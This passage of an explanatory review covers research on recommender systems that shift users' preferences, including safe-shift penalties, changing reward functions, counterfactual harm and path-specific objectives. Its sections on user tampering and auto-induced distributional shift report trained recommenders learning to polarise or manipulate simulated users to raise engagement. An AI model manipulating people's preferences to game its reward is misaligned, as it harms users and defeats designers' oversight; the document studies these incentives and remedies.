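A platform would need accurate user profiles to use the gradient method. In the film experiment, ratings predicted from the inferred profiles were typically off by 1.4 to 1.9 stars out of five, depending on the genre. The experiment then treated these profiles as the users' true tastes, so it doesn't show how well the method works when the profiles are wrong.

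The platform would also need to know how tastes change. If the attraction weight of every item in the illustration with A and B were 0.05 instead of 0.5, the user's profile would stay much closer to her inherent one. Always showing B would then give a 12.4% probability of harm and a 65% click-through rate, compared with 10.4% and 79% for always showing A. A platform that overestimated its influence and chose B as the safer item would therefore lose clicks and increase harm.

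The results of Liu and colleagues make such a mistake plausible, and assuming attraction when users follow biased assimilation could be even worse. De Pasquale and colleagues identify two major obstacles to designing recommenders this way. Few models have been validated, and it is hard to get data that follows users over time or shows what they would have done under a different policy. Mariano and Frasca likewise assume that the recommender knows users' opinions, the network that connects users, and how attached they are to their beliefs.

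Some designs are meant to learn from users' behaviour instead of assuming a known model. Mariano and Frasca describe one by Chandrasekaran and colleagues that adjusts its recommendations using live click data and balances engagement against polarisation. Clicks are less useful for preventing harmful organic choices, because the platform usually can't see those choices.

The platform would also need labels and profiles for items it doesn't host. Filters normally assess only what people post on a platform or link to from it, whereas this method requires estimating how much each harmful item elsewhere would appeal to each user. If a new site of fabricated stories appeared, the platform would have to find it, label it and recalculate its policy before the method could reduce the site's appeal.

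Speed is less of an obstacle, since a platform could update its long-term plan occasionally and use a simpler rule for each recommendation. De Pasquale and colleagues describe a rule that gives each group of items a target for exposure and raises the scores of groups that have fallen behind, in proportion to the shortfall. The platform could set the targets with a slower calculation, and the rule would keep to them quickly and with little computation. But if the platform had misjudged how tastes change, the targets would be wrong, and the rule would steer users towards them just as reliably.

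## Harm measured as unwanted change in preferences

In the example with items A and B, a platform can prevent almost all harmful choices by always showing B, because this turns a user who slightly prefers A into one who strongly prefers B. If harm means changing people's tastes in ways they would not accept, the platform may be harming this user even as it makes her safer. This definition needs a standard for separating acceptable changes from unacceptable ones, and researchers have proposed several.

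### Distance from a safe shift

Engagement metrics don't account for changes in a user's preferences, so a recommender could replace everything she cares about and still score well as long as she kept clicking. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes penalizing such changes without defining which ones are bad. A designer chooses a course of preference change that seems trustworthy, called a "safe shift", and treats large departures from it as a sign that the recommender needs a closer look.

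Their measure of the departure is

distance = Σ E[x · u − x · u_safe]

Here x is the profile of the item the user chooses in a given round, u is her profile at that point, and u_safe is the profile she would have had by then under the safe shift. E averages over the items she might choose, and Σ adds up the rounds. Each term is therefore how much she values her choice in that round, minus how much she would have valued it under the safe shift.

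Suppose the news feed has moved its reader's preferences from (1, 1) to (0.5, 1.5), and the safe shift is no change. When she reads an angry column with the profile (0, 2), its value to her is 3, but it would have been 2 under her old preferences, so this round adds 1 to the distance. If she instead reads the guide to hospital waiting times, with the profile (2, 0), its value to her is 1, but it would have been 2 under her old preferences, so the round subtracts 1. Unlike an ordinary distance, this measure can be negative.

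The measure also covers only the items the user chooses, so it can miss the loss of an entire interest. Suppose the profile of the earlier reader, who lost her interest in gardening, has one number for columns and one for gardening. If her profile changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0) while she reads only columns, each with the profile (2, 0), every column is worth 2 to her before and after the change. The distance is therefore zero, although she has lost something she cared about. Carroll and colleagues note that designers could easily substitute another measure, and one that compared the two profiles directly would detect this loss.

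The choice of safe shift matters more than the formula. The simplest candidate is the user's initial preferences, which treats every change as suspect. Carroll and colleagues call this proposal very crude, because people's tastes change all the time. A recommender that only minimised this distance would try to keep tastes fixed, for example by playing a 30-year-old the same bands they liked when they joined a music service at 15.

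Their other candidate baseline allows for preferences to change. Ideally, they would measure how a user's preferences would evolve if she could see and consider all the content there is, with no recommender narrowing it down. Nobody can observe such a user, so they substitute a recommender that picks at random and call the resulting changes "natural preference shifts". A random feed isn't optimized for any goal, but it still reflects whatever is in the catalogue. If publishers fill the catalogue with angry columns, a random feed will consist mostly of angry columns, and the resulting change in preferences will count as natural.

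Both baselines also penalise good changes. A listener who discovers jazz through a good recommendation departs from her initial tastes and probably from her natural shift too. Carroll and colleagues accept this drawback for the sake of caution. When they train recommenders to avoid large shifts, they hedge by giving some weight to each baseline and some to current engagement.

### When earlier and later selves disagree

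Even if we can measure how far a user's preferences have moved from a baseline, we still have to decide what to do when she is happy with her new tastes. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in general terms in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a system that acts in rounds, has a single reward function that scores every outcome. In their version, a person has a separate reward function for each "cognitive state", which includes any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect her judgement.

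In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy content, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his original state. Bob's original self and his conspiracy-theorist self score these actions differently.

| | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracies |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Over three rounds, Bob with his original preferences would give a total of 30 to a system that did nothing and −300 to one that kept showing him conspiracies. As a conspiracy theorist, he would give them −300 and 300, respectively. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have.

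A system can appear to resolve the ambiguity by judging each round by Bob's preferences at the time. Showing conspiracies then scores −100 in the first round and 100 in each of the next two, for a total of 100, compared with 30 for doing nothing. One could argue that Bob is therefore better off as a conspiracy theorist, if these scores are right and a point means the same to him before and after his preferences change. Philosophers and economists dispute the second assumption.

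Another of the paper's examples makes this assumption look worse. One version of a person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the other scores them at 25 and 20. Both versions prefer inaction, but a system that adds up scores round by round will keep influencing the person until the last round, because the second version scores everything higher.

The paper compares eight objectives that a system could pursue. The table shows what each permits in three examples, with Bob starting in his original state. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would be miserable if the system encouraged him to become one. In the clickbait example, users enjoy clickbait at first, but it leaves them disillusioned with later recommendations.

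| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Show Bob conspiracies? | Push Derek into poetry? | Serve clickbait? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person in each round | Yes | No | Only in the last round |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Yes | Yes, until the last round | No |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | No | Yes | Yes |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | No | Yes | Yes |
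| Constrained real-time reward | The person in each round, but the system may not alter the natural course of change | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later rounds | No | Yes | Yes, until users are disillusioned |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designer picks | Depends on the version | Depends on the version | Depends on the version |
| ParetoUD | Every version, compared with inaction | No | No | No |

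Real-time reward gives a system an incentive to make people easier to please. Recommenders trained to maximise clicks over long periods roughly follow this objective, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple case with two reward functions and an irreversible change, such a system will change the person if it plans far enough ahead and the change raises the long-run average reward. Final reward is even more permissive because it leaves out original Bob's objection, so converting him increases the reward even if there is only one round.

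Under initial reward, the system gains nothing from making a user easier to please. But if Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system starts, it will act to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind. The paper calls this reward lock-in. Initial reward can also push people away from their starting point. The young, ambitious Derek values being a poet above everything, so the system holds him to that goal, even though as a poet he rates every round at −10.

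Scoring by natural shifts, meaning by the preferences people would have developed without the system, avoids locking them into their starting tastes, but it fails Derek. Without the system, he would have gone on dreaming of poetry, so the system serves that dream even though he is unhappy as a poet. It likewise keeps serving clickbait to a disillusioned user because she would have enjoyed it had the system not changed her. A myopic system makes similar mistakes whenever the appeal is immediate and the drawbacks come later. A privileged reward can work well, but only if the designer already knows which version of a person's preferences to trust.

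The two objectives that get "no" throughout do so because they are very cautious. Constrained real-time reward forbids any change that would not have happened anyway, even an improvement. ParetoUD allows a change if every version of the person rates the policy that causes it at least as highly as inaction. Among the policies that pass, it picks one where no alternative would be better for one version without being worse for another. It would help Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, because the stuck Taylor, the cook and the teacher all rate staying stuck as worst. But versions of a person rarely agree like this, and in the examples of Bob, Derek and clickbait, both objectives allow only the default action.

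That is a serious limitation for a recommender, which has to show something. It is also unclear what should count as inaction. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues use serving ordinary news, and acknowledge that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. Their examples prove that each objective can fail, but don't measure how often it would fail on a real platform. Carroll and colleagues also rely on their own judgement to decide which outcomes are acceptable.

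### Asking people how they want to change

Derek and Bob might have meta-preferences that their reward functions leave out. Derek may want to be a poet whether or not it makes him happy, and Bob may want to be someone who does not fall for conspiracies. In Carroll and colleagues' 2024 framework, a person can express these meta-preferences only indirectly, by scoring the system's actions. The paper suggests letting reward functions score the change from one cognitive state to another.

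Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that if a recommender learned users' meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences), it could give them more of what they want while respecting their autonomy. Designers would no longer have to guess which preference shifts are safe. One user might welcome a feed that broadens her taste in music but want her political views left alone, while another might want the opposite.

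A common alternative is to serve a person's idealised preferences, the ones she would have with full information, careful reflection, no pressure and plenty of time. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) argue in *Recognising the importance of preference change* that this approach still relies on a meta-preference, a view about which preferences should count, because it assumes that reflection and information make a preference worth respecting. They conclude that every account of someone's best interests needs meta-preferences.

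*Constructive Alignment* proposes using a person's meta-preferences as limits on what a system may do, rather than as another quantity to maximise. The system would still pursue its best estimate of her wellbeing, but only with policies that respect those limits. Under a weighted sum, by contrast, a large enough gain elsewhere could justify even a large breach of them.

The proposals depend on information that clicks do not provide. If the reader clicks on an angry column, the platform learns that she likes it, but not whether she wants to like it. It would have to ask her, and her answers could change with her tastes. In the opening example of Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper, a woman with health problems tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, then later tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. Both requests express a view about how the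 assistant should treat her wishes. An assistant that always followed the earlier instruction would hold people to resolutions they have good reason to drop, but one that always followed the later instruction would make resolutions useless. And if a feed had caused the change of mind, her later answer would be a poor guide to whether she accepted the feed's influence.

### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

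Safe shifts are defined by comparing a person's preferences with those she would have had without the recommender's influence. Other researchers apply the same idea to outcomes of any kind, treating an action as harmful if it leaves someone worse off than she would have been without it. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm this way using causal models, which represent how events cause one another and can be used to work out what would have happened if one event had been different. The paper shows that definitions based only on what actually happened conflict with basic intuitions about harm in some cases.

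Suppose that, without recommendations, 15% of a platform's users would read fabricated stories, and that two feeds each cut this to 10%. The first feed diverts a third of those readers and affects nobody else. The second diverts all of them but draws in another 10% of the platform's users, who would not otherwise have read such stories. The feeds are equally good when measured by the share of users who read fabricated stories. A counterfactual measure instead compares what each user reads with what they would have read without recommendations. By that measure, the first feed harms nobody, while the second harms one user in ten but benefits more users than the first.

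The distinction can affect decisions. Richens and colleagues applied their definition to drug doses, using a model based on trial data. They found doses that were much less harmful than those chosen by the standard method, which relies on average effect, without making the treatment less effective.

No experiment can show directly which individuals a feed has harmed, because nobody uses the platform both with and without that feed. A randomised trial of the feeds above would yield only the totals of 15% and 10%, which are consistent with any share of harmed users from 0% to 10%. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) shows that, under certain assumptions, data can still bound the average harm from software that helps experts make predictions. In that paper, Richens and colleagues' definition compares an expert's prediction made with the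 software to the one she would have made alone.

The expert working alone is a natural baseline, but a recommender has no equally obvious one. In the example with A and B, always showing A is very beneficial compared with making no recommendations, but harmful compared with always showing B.

In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) assign each outcome a utility, or measure of how good it is, and make the standard for judging harm explicit by adding a default utility to the model. People can then argue openly about what a platform owes its users, but the model does not settle the argument. Someone who thinks platforms should only avoid making things worse will choose a lower default than someone who thinks platforms should protect users as well as they can.

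Harm from a change in preferences is usually harder to judge than harm from a drug dose, because people may judge the change by their new preferences. Bob, now a conspiracy theorist, thinks the recommender system has benefited him. A causal model can show how he came to think so, but it can't determine whether he is right.

### Two definitions, opposite rankings

The illustration shows how much measures of preference change can differ from the probability of harm. If the recommender picks A or B at random, the user's profile settles at 0.68, which is her natural shift. The distances are calculated per choice, after her tastes have settled.

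| Recommendation | Probability of harm | Distance from initial preferences | Distance from natural shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 5.6% | 1.35 | 0.62 |
| Always B | 0.4% | 1.63 | 2.32 |
| A or B at random | 20.3% | 0.43 | 0 |

For example, the items B consumes have an average profile of −1.465, and her own profile has moved from 0.2 to −0.91, a change of −1.11. Multiplying the average item profile by this change gives a distance of 1.63 from her initial preferences.

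Measuring harm against either baseline ranks the three policies in the opposite order to the probability of harm. B makes the user least likely to choose the harmful item, but it moves her preferences furthest from both baselines. The random recommender leads to the most harmful choices, yet its distance from the natural shift is zero by definition. For this user, the natural shift is towards the harmful item.

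The two definitions conflict because the distance formula doesn't account for which items are harmful. A shift towards fabricated stories can have the same distance as an equally large shift away from them. The definitions could agree with other numbers. For example, if the harmful item were on B's side instead, showing A would both reduce harmful choices and change the user's tastes less.

In this example, though, no policy can fully satisfy both definitions. If the user's tastes stayed at 0.2, always showing A would give the lowest possible probability of harm, 11.3%. Any policy that gets below this has to let her tastes move. A designer could penalize both kinds of harm, but the result would depend on the weights, which neither definition specifies. If one percentage point of harm counts as much as one point of click-through rate, B scores higher than A only if the penalty per unit of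 distance is below about 10 points.

### Is steering someone away from harm manipulation?

A platform that chooses B does so because of how B will change the user's tastes. She has not asked for this change, she would currently rather see A, and nobody tells her the purpose of the feed. If a platform used the same calculations to turn supporters of one party into supporters of another, most people would call it manipulation.

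Changing someone as a side effect is different from choosing an action because it will change her. A platform that ignored its influence on the user would still show A, but it would have no reason to show B. One could argue that every feed changes people, since A moves the user's profile by 0.88, B moves it by 1.11, and leaving her with no recommendations would move it by about 1.07. If some influence is unavoidable, the argument goes, the platform may as well choose the kind that keeps her safe. This argument overlooks the difference between side effects and intended changes. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 definition of an incentive to influence covers both kinds of influence. They contrast it with Everitt and colleagues' narrower definition, which covers only influence a system can use to achieve its goal.

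It is not always wrong to set out to change someone, as teachers and therapists do. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives the example of Diana, who is tired and whose AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While she is tired she does not want to be nudged, but once she has energy she is glad it happened and wants the trainer to do it again next time. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with "tired" in place of "original" and "energised" in place of "conspiracy theorist". Many people would still nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

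If they are right, no rule based only on the scores and how actions change the person can distinguish good influence from bad, because it would have to treat Diana and Bob alike. The example suggests that a verdict on B has to depend on what the user is being steered towards and what she thinks of it. It does not prove that nudging Diana is acceptable. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the nudge might be paternalistic, and they rate it as hard to assess.

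Philosophers have suggested ways to take the affected person's view into account. According to Carroll and colleagues, Paul and Sunstein (2019) hold that a nudge is legitimate if it leaves people better off by their own later judgement. Pettigrew (2022) objects that the nudge may have manipulated that judgement, and proposes requiring people's approval both before and after the nudge. ParetoUD extends Pettigrew's idea to long series of actions by requiring approval from every version of the person.

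Under attraction, later approval is almost useless as a test, because the user ends up liking B if the platform shows her B and liking A even more if it shows her A. Pettigrew's test is more demanding, and B fails it if judged by her initial tastes, since she starts out slightly averse to B. But someone can enjoy stories of cover-ups and still not want to become a person who believes false ones. If she holds that meta-preference both before and after her tastes change, B could pass. The user profile does not include meta-preferences, so one cannot tell from the model whether B passes.

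The most convincing defence of B is therefore that the user agreed to it. A platform could tell people that it can make fabricated stories less tempting by changing what it shows them, and let them decide. For those who accept, the feed would be helping them make a change they had chosen. Asking for consent would probably help least with the people most at risk, because someone who already seeks out such stories may see no reason to accept. Pettigrew's test would also rule out steering her against her will.

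A platform might steer such users anyway, because a person who believes a fabricated health story can endanger her family as well as herself. That reason might justify the manipulation, but it would still be manipulation. The platform would also need to be highly accurate in deciding which stories are fabricated, and outsiders would need some way to check, since a company with commercial reasons to change people's tastes could easily describe its aims as protective.

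## Penalising preference change and removing the incentive for it

A recommender can learn to change its users' tastes without anyone at the company intending it. If some tastes are easier to satisfy than others, a system trained for long-run engagement can learn to move people towards those tastes because doing so increases engagement. Researchers have tried to penalise such changes, and to train recommenders in ways that remove the incentive to cause them.

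### Why changing users can pay

Most ranking models predict how a user will react to the next item. Reinforcement learning instead trains a system by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a long series of actions, so it can give up clicks now for more later. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) uses the term "user tampering" for a recommender changing people's opinions or preferences to increase engagement. By the paper's definition, a recommender exploits tampering if its policy differs from the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

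In the simulation, a recommender shows a user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing an article from the opposing side raises the probability that a partisan user clicks on articles from her own side, to at most 75%. This is a simplified model based on evidence that exposure to opposing views can polarise people.

One simulated user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on an article from any other source. Showing her 30 left-wing articles would earn 12 clicks on average. If the recommender instead showed her eight right-wing articles and 22 left-wing ones, the right-wing articles would earn only 0.8 clicks, but the total would still be higher if her chance of clicking on each of the 22 left-wing articles rose above 51%. At the 75% maximum, the total would be 17.3 clicks.

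Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the total future reward from each possible action. With left-wing users, the resulting policy spent roughly the first quarter of the session testing their reactions to centrist and left-wing articles. It then showed them mostly right-wing articles for a quarter of the session and mostly left-wing ones for the rest. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It gave centrists what they already liked, because nothing it showed them could change their tastes. The policy behaved the same way with simulated users it had not been trained on.

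A much simpler policy earned about as much reward. It picked sources at random for the first ten articles and then stuck with whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying because training repeatedly led to tampering even though a similarly rewarding alternative existed. The result also suggests that a recommender can avoid deliberate tampering without losing much engagement. However, the comparison is imperfect because some of the random articles also polarised users.

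The strategy depends on how people react to opposing views. If tastes followed the attraction rule, right-wing articles would weaken this user's interest in left-wing ones, so the recommender would do better to show her left-wing articles from the start. It would still be changing her tastes, but without a loss of clicks that might reveal it was doing so.

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that most existing solutions to "reward tampering", in which a system interferes with the process that scores it, do not transfer to recommenders. These solutions require a user's true preferences to have no effect on what the system observes next, but a recommender learns from clicks, which depend on those preferences. Another solution is to freeze a model of the user's initial preferences and reward the recommender for the clicks that this model predicts. That removes the incentive to change her preferences,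 but if she later became interested in politics for her own reasons, the recommender would still treat her as uninterested.

### Why a short horizon is not enough

Training a recommender only for the next click can fail to stop it from learning to shift users' preferences, as Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) show in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in the data it later receives, for example by changing its users. A learner that ignores future rewards should not respond to the benefits of causing this shift, but the benefits still exist, and a change to the training method can make the learner respond to them.

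They tested this with a game in which a learner repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate. Its reward depends on both its current choice and its previous one, which it cannot observe.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a full point, so a learner that ignores the future should always defect. Cooperating corresponds to changing a user's preferences, since it means accepting a loss now for a larger gain later.

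Simple learners defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large populations, the learners often ended up cooperating. Each learner still optimised only its immediate reward, but those that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at each comparison, so the method copied them.

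Q-learning failed in three of five runs even without this selection. In those runs it cooperated 80–90% of the time, although it gave future rewards no weight. It usually repeated its last choice, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, for a reward of 0, and defected after defecting, for a reward of −0.5. This made cooperating look about as good as defecting, although defecting would have earned more in every round.

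As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved learners between copies of the game, so that when one learner made a sacrifice, a different one benefited. This "context swapping" brought cooperation down to near its original level in most tests but did not work well in a simulation of news recommendation. In that simulation, population-based training made recommenders accurate sooner and changed users' interests more, though the extra change appeared only in recommenders more than 60% accurate. Interests would have shifted anyway, because the simulated users were designed to become more interested in whatever topic they saw.

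Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest using long-horizon planning only for the parts of a recommender that serve other interests, such as those of content creators, and using a short-horizon model for users' engagement. This would remove one incentive to change users' preferences, but the recommendations themselves would still change them. In the earlier illustration, a recommender trained to get the next click would still show item A, and the user's tastes would still move towards the harmful item.

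### Estimating a shift before it happens

In their 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues propose estimating how a new policy would change people's preferences before any real user encounters it. They train a neural network on logs of what a platform showed each user and what she chose. The network outputs a range of preferences she might now have, with a probability for each, and a fixed rule much like the multinomial logit converts these into a prediction of her next choice. To predict well, the network has to learn how preferences change.

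The platform can then simulate the new policy. In each round, the policy selects some items, the network predicts a choice, and both are added to the simulated user's history. Averaging many simulations gives an estimate of how preferences would change. To compare this with a user's natural shift, the method also infers her initial preferences from her later behaviour and simulates how they would have developed if her recommendations had been random from the start.

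The last step is to retrain the recommender on simulated users, with a penalty for distance from the safe shifts. Let x be the profile of the item she chooses, u her current profile, u₀ her initial one, and uₙ the one she would have had under the natural shift. With weights ν₁ and ν₂ on the two distances, the reward in each round is

x · u − ν₁(x · u − x · u₀) − ν₂(x · u − x · uₙ)

which rearranges to

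(1 − ν₁ − ν₂)(x · u) + ν₁(x · u₀) + ν₂(x · uₙ)

The penalised reward is therefore a weighted average of how much three versions of the user would value the item. Carroll and colleagues weight the three equally in their experiments. Their pseudocode adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward shifts, but the objective in the text has the right sign.

### What the penalty achieved in simulation

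Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can observe a real person's true preferences. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle. It starts at around 130 degrees and tends to move towards the preferences she expects the feed to satisfy. In two regions of the circle, users choose more predictably, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving them there. The researchers acknowledge that they built the simulation so that reinforcement learning would manipulate preferences. The results can therefore show whether a penalty helps when manipulation increases engagement, but not how often it does so on real platforms.

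The table gives each recommender's total score when both training and measurement use the users' true behaviour. Engagement is the value of the chosen items under the user's current preferences.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural shift | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
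| Short horizon, penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long horizon, penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender gets the most engagement, but with items that would have been worth nothing to users under their original preferences. The short-horizon recommender moves preferences in the same direction, though much less.

The penalty reduces the long-horizon recommender's engagement by 30%, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as slight. Its engagement is then only about 8% below that of the unpenalised short-horizon recommender. Penalising the short-horizon recommender raises its engagement, but Carroll and colleagues describe the behaviour of penalised short-horizon systems as somewhat arbitrary, so this gain may not recur elsewhere.

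Penalised training directly maximises the sum, so the rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is weaker evidence than it seems. The paper's plots of the preferences themselves are better evidence, and they show preferences staying closer to both safe shifts under the penalty. The penalised long-horizon recommender may even have overcorrected. Its items were worth 6.21 under users' initial preferences but only 5.28 under the preferences they had developed, so it was partly serving preferences that users no longer had.

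A real platform would have to use learned models of its users both to train a recommender and to evaluate it. The next table shows the long-horizon recommenders that Carroll and colleagues trained this way.

| Recommender | True engagement | True sum | Sum estimated by the learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 6.40 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| Penalty | 5.48 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

The penalty worked almost as well with the learned model as it had with the true behaviour. The learned model was much less reliable for evaluating recommenders, and gave the unpenalised one more than double its true score. Its estimates correctly ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, but they put the penalised recommender trained on the learned model slightly ahead of the one trained on true behaviour, when it was really slightly behind. The paper's claim that the estimates keep the policies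 in the right order is therefore not quite correct. A policy trained against a model's predictions is likely to score well on that model, so a platform should check it against other data.

The learned model also relies on the rule that links preferences to choices. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimated preferences held up fairly well when this rule was somewhat wrong, and that the error made predictions of choices worse, which a platform can measure. But different preferences can sometimes lead to the same choices, so accurate predictions do not prove that the estimated preferences are right. The logs must also include people with the same history who were given different items, because otherwise the platform cannot learn from them how other items would have affected those people.

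### Scoring a recommender as if it could not change tastes

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to change preferences instead of penalising the change. They recommend this approach for anything "delicate", meaning that its ideal state is hard to specify and deliberate influence could easily harm it, and users' preferences are one of their main examples. Under a path-specific objective, a recommender gets credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the user's preferences. It can still benefit from earning the user's loyalty, for instance.

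The designer estimates how a user's preferences would have developed under a default policy, such as random recommendations, and scores the recommender as if the user had those preferences. A simpler version scores it by the preferences the user had at the start.

The paper illustrates the idea with an agent that has to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long route earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and collects the 10 points. An agent with a path-specific objective takes the long route, because its score is calculated as if the person were still on the path. If the person falls in by accident, it takes the short route. A recommender with this kind of objective could likewise respond to a user's new interest in politics without gaining anything by creating that interest.

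Farquhar and colleagues tried three versions in the news simulation that Krueger's team had used. All three slowed the drift in preferences but did not stop it. They did not meaningfully reduce accuracy, and they added less than 15% to the training time. Users grew more interested in whatever they saw, so an accurate recommender strengthened their tastes as a side effect, and even random recommendations caused some drift. Context swapping slowed the drift more at first but eventually led to more of it, because it made the recommender more accurate.

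The approach is therefore safe only if the side effects are harmless. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a user for whom the most interesting content would also be radicalising. Similarly, in the illustration with items A and B, A gets more clicks when the user's tastes are held at their starting point, so a path-specific objective selects it, although B would lead to far less harm once her real tastes had settled.

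Adding a penalty for harmful choices would not change this, because the penalty makes no difference when tastes are treated as fixed. Chee and colleagues' method reduces harm by choosing items for their effect on tastes, and a path-specific objective leaves out that effect. A platform therefore has to choose between the two approaches for each taste.

A designer would also struggle to measure what the objective requires. A recommendation affects what a user clicks on today, and that click can affect later engagement both directly and by changing the user's preferences. No experiment can allow one of these effects while preventing the other. Farquhar and colleagues note that, beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot identify the quantity the system should maximise. The designer also needs a simulator or further assumptions, and the result can be no better than its model of the user.

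### Keeping preferences in place

Dean and Morgenstern look for recommendations that keep a user's preferences near their starting point, assuming that her preferences change through biased assimilation. Always showing her the item closest to her tastes fails because, unless the match is exact, repetition pulls her preferences all the way to that item. If many users start near the same item, they all end up with identical tastes, which Dean and Morgenstern call "mode collapse".

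Their solution is to pick items at random from a mix whose effects on the user's preferences balance out. If her profile is p and an item's profile is q, the average change before rescaling is proportional to Σp, where Σ is the average of the matrix qqᵀ over the mix. The direction of her profile stays the same on average if Σp points the same way as p, which makes p an eigenvector of Σ. If p is also the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, the mix tends to correct small deviations.

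Take the news feed's reader, with her profile scaled to (0.71, 0.71). Suppose the feed alternates at random between articles with the profiles (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), one slightly more practical than she is and the other slightly more distrustful. Then

Σ = [0.50, 0.48; 0.48, 0.50]

with the semicolon separating the rows. Its eigenvalues are 0.98 along her original direction and 0.02 at right angles to it, so any sideways drift soon becomes small relative to the rest of her profile. Her affinity for the articles averages 0.99, against 1 for a perfect match, so the mix costs almost no engagement.

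A balanced mix of very different articles would be less stable. With equal shares of (1, 0) and (0, 1), both eigenvalues are 0.5. Her tastes would not move on average, but if a chance run of angry columns shifted them, nothing would bring them back.

The mix of similar articles would also keep her roughly in place under attraction, because its average profile is (0.70, 0.70). A platform could therefore use it without knowing which rule its users followed.

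To use the method, a platform needs suitable articles on both sides of a user's tastes. It also needs to know those tastes, although Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which it can infer them from the user's reactions. Their guarantee also requires the user to become less sensitive to recommendations over time. If the user's sensitivity after t recommendations is proportional to 1/(t + s), the guarantee does not exclude any outcome until t is more than 28 times s. The paper's 100 simulated trials are better evidence that the method works, since preferences settled near the target. Success would not always be desirable, because a reader who already liked fabricated stories would continue to like them.

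### Limiting exposure to health risks

Designers can also leave preferences out of the objective and limit how much of certain content builds up in the feed. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes 2020 work by Singh and colleagues that maximises users' positive feedback while limiting their cumulative exposure to health risks. Their method uses conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages only the worst cases.

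Suppose 95 of a platform's 100 users each see one post about extreme dieting in a month, and the other five each see 200. The average is about 11 posts, which a platform might consider acceptable. The conditional value at risk for the worst 5%, which is the average among those five users, is 200. A limit on this figure would force the recommender to change what it shows the most exposed users, even if everyone else saw almost no such posts.

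This constraint addresses the harm that builds up from permitted items more directly than any of the penalties on preference change. But it requires a risk score for each item, which may have to vary with the user, and it does little about harmful items that people find for themselves. If A carried no health risk of its own, the constraint would allow the recommender to show it every time, whatever the user later looked for elsewhere.

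### Whether deployed recommenders plan ahead

These remedies matter most if platforms already train recommenders for long-run engagement. In 2022, Carroll and colleagues wrote that recommenders had traditionally optimised over short horizons but were increasingly trained with reinforcement learning. They cited work by YouTube, Meta and others, and reported significant improvements in real-world performance.

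Kasirzadeh and Evans likewise write that Facebook had begun to integrate such systems. They cite two Facebook papers, one about a general-purpose toolkit for reinforcement learning and the other about a system that controls how often to deliver products. Neither shows that Facebook ranked its main feed this way. X's published feed code suggests that X doesn't rank its feed this way either, since it scores posts by predicted immediate reactions.

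A short-horizon score may not remove the incentive to change preferences, however, because someone still has to choose the weights on those reactions. A company may do so by testing several versions for weeks and keeping the one that brings people back most often. This resembles population-based training, in which selection favoured learners that sacrificed immediate reward even though none of them took the future into account. The resemblance is loose, because a company compares far fewer versions and its tests may end before changes in taste affect how often people return. But an auditor who checked only whether a platform used reinforcement learning would miss the possibility that such testing could favour versions that change preferences.

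## Harm measured as the gap between engagement and welfare, and ranking to close it

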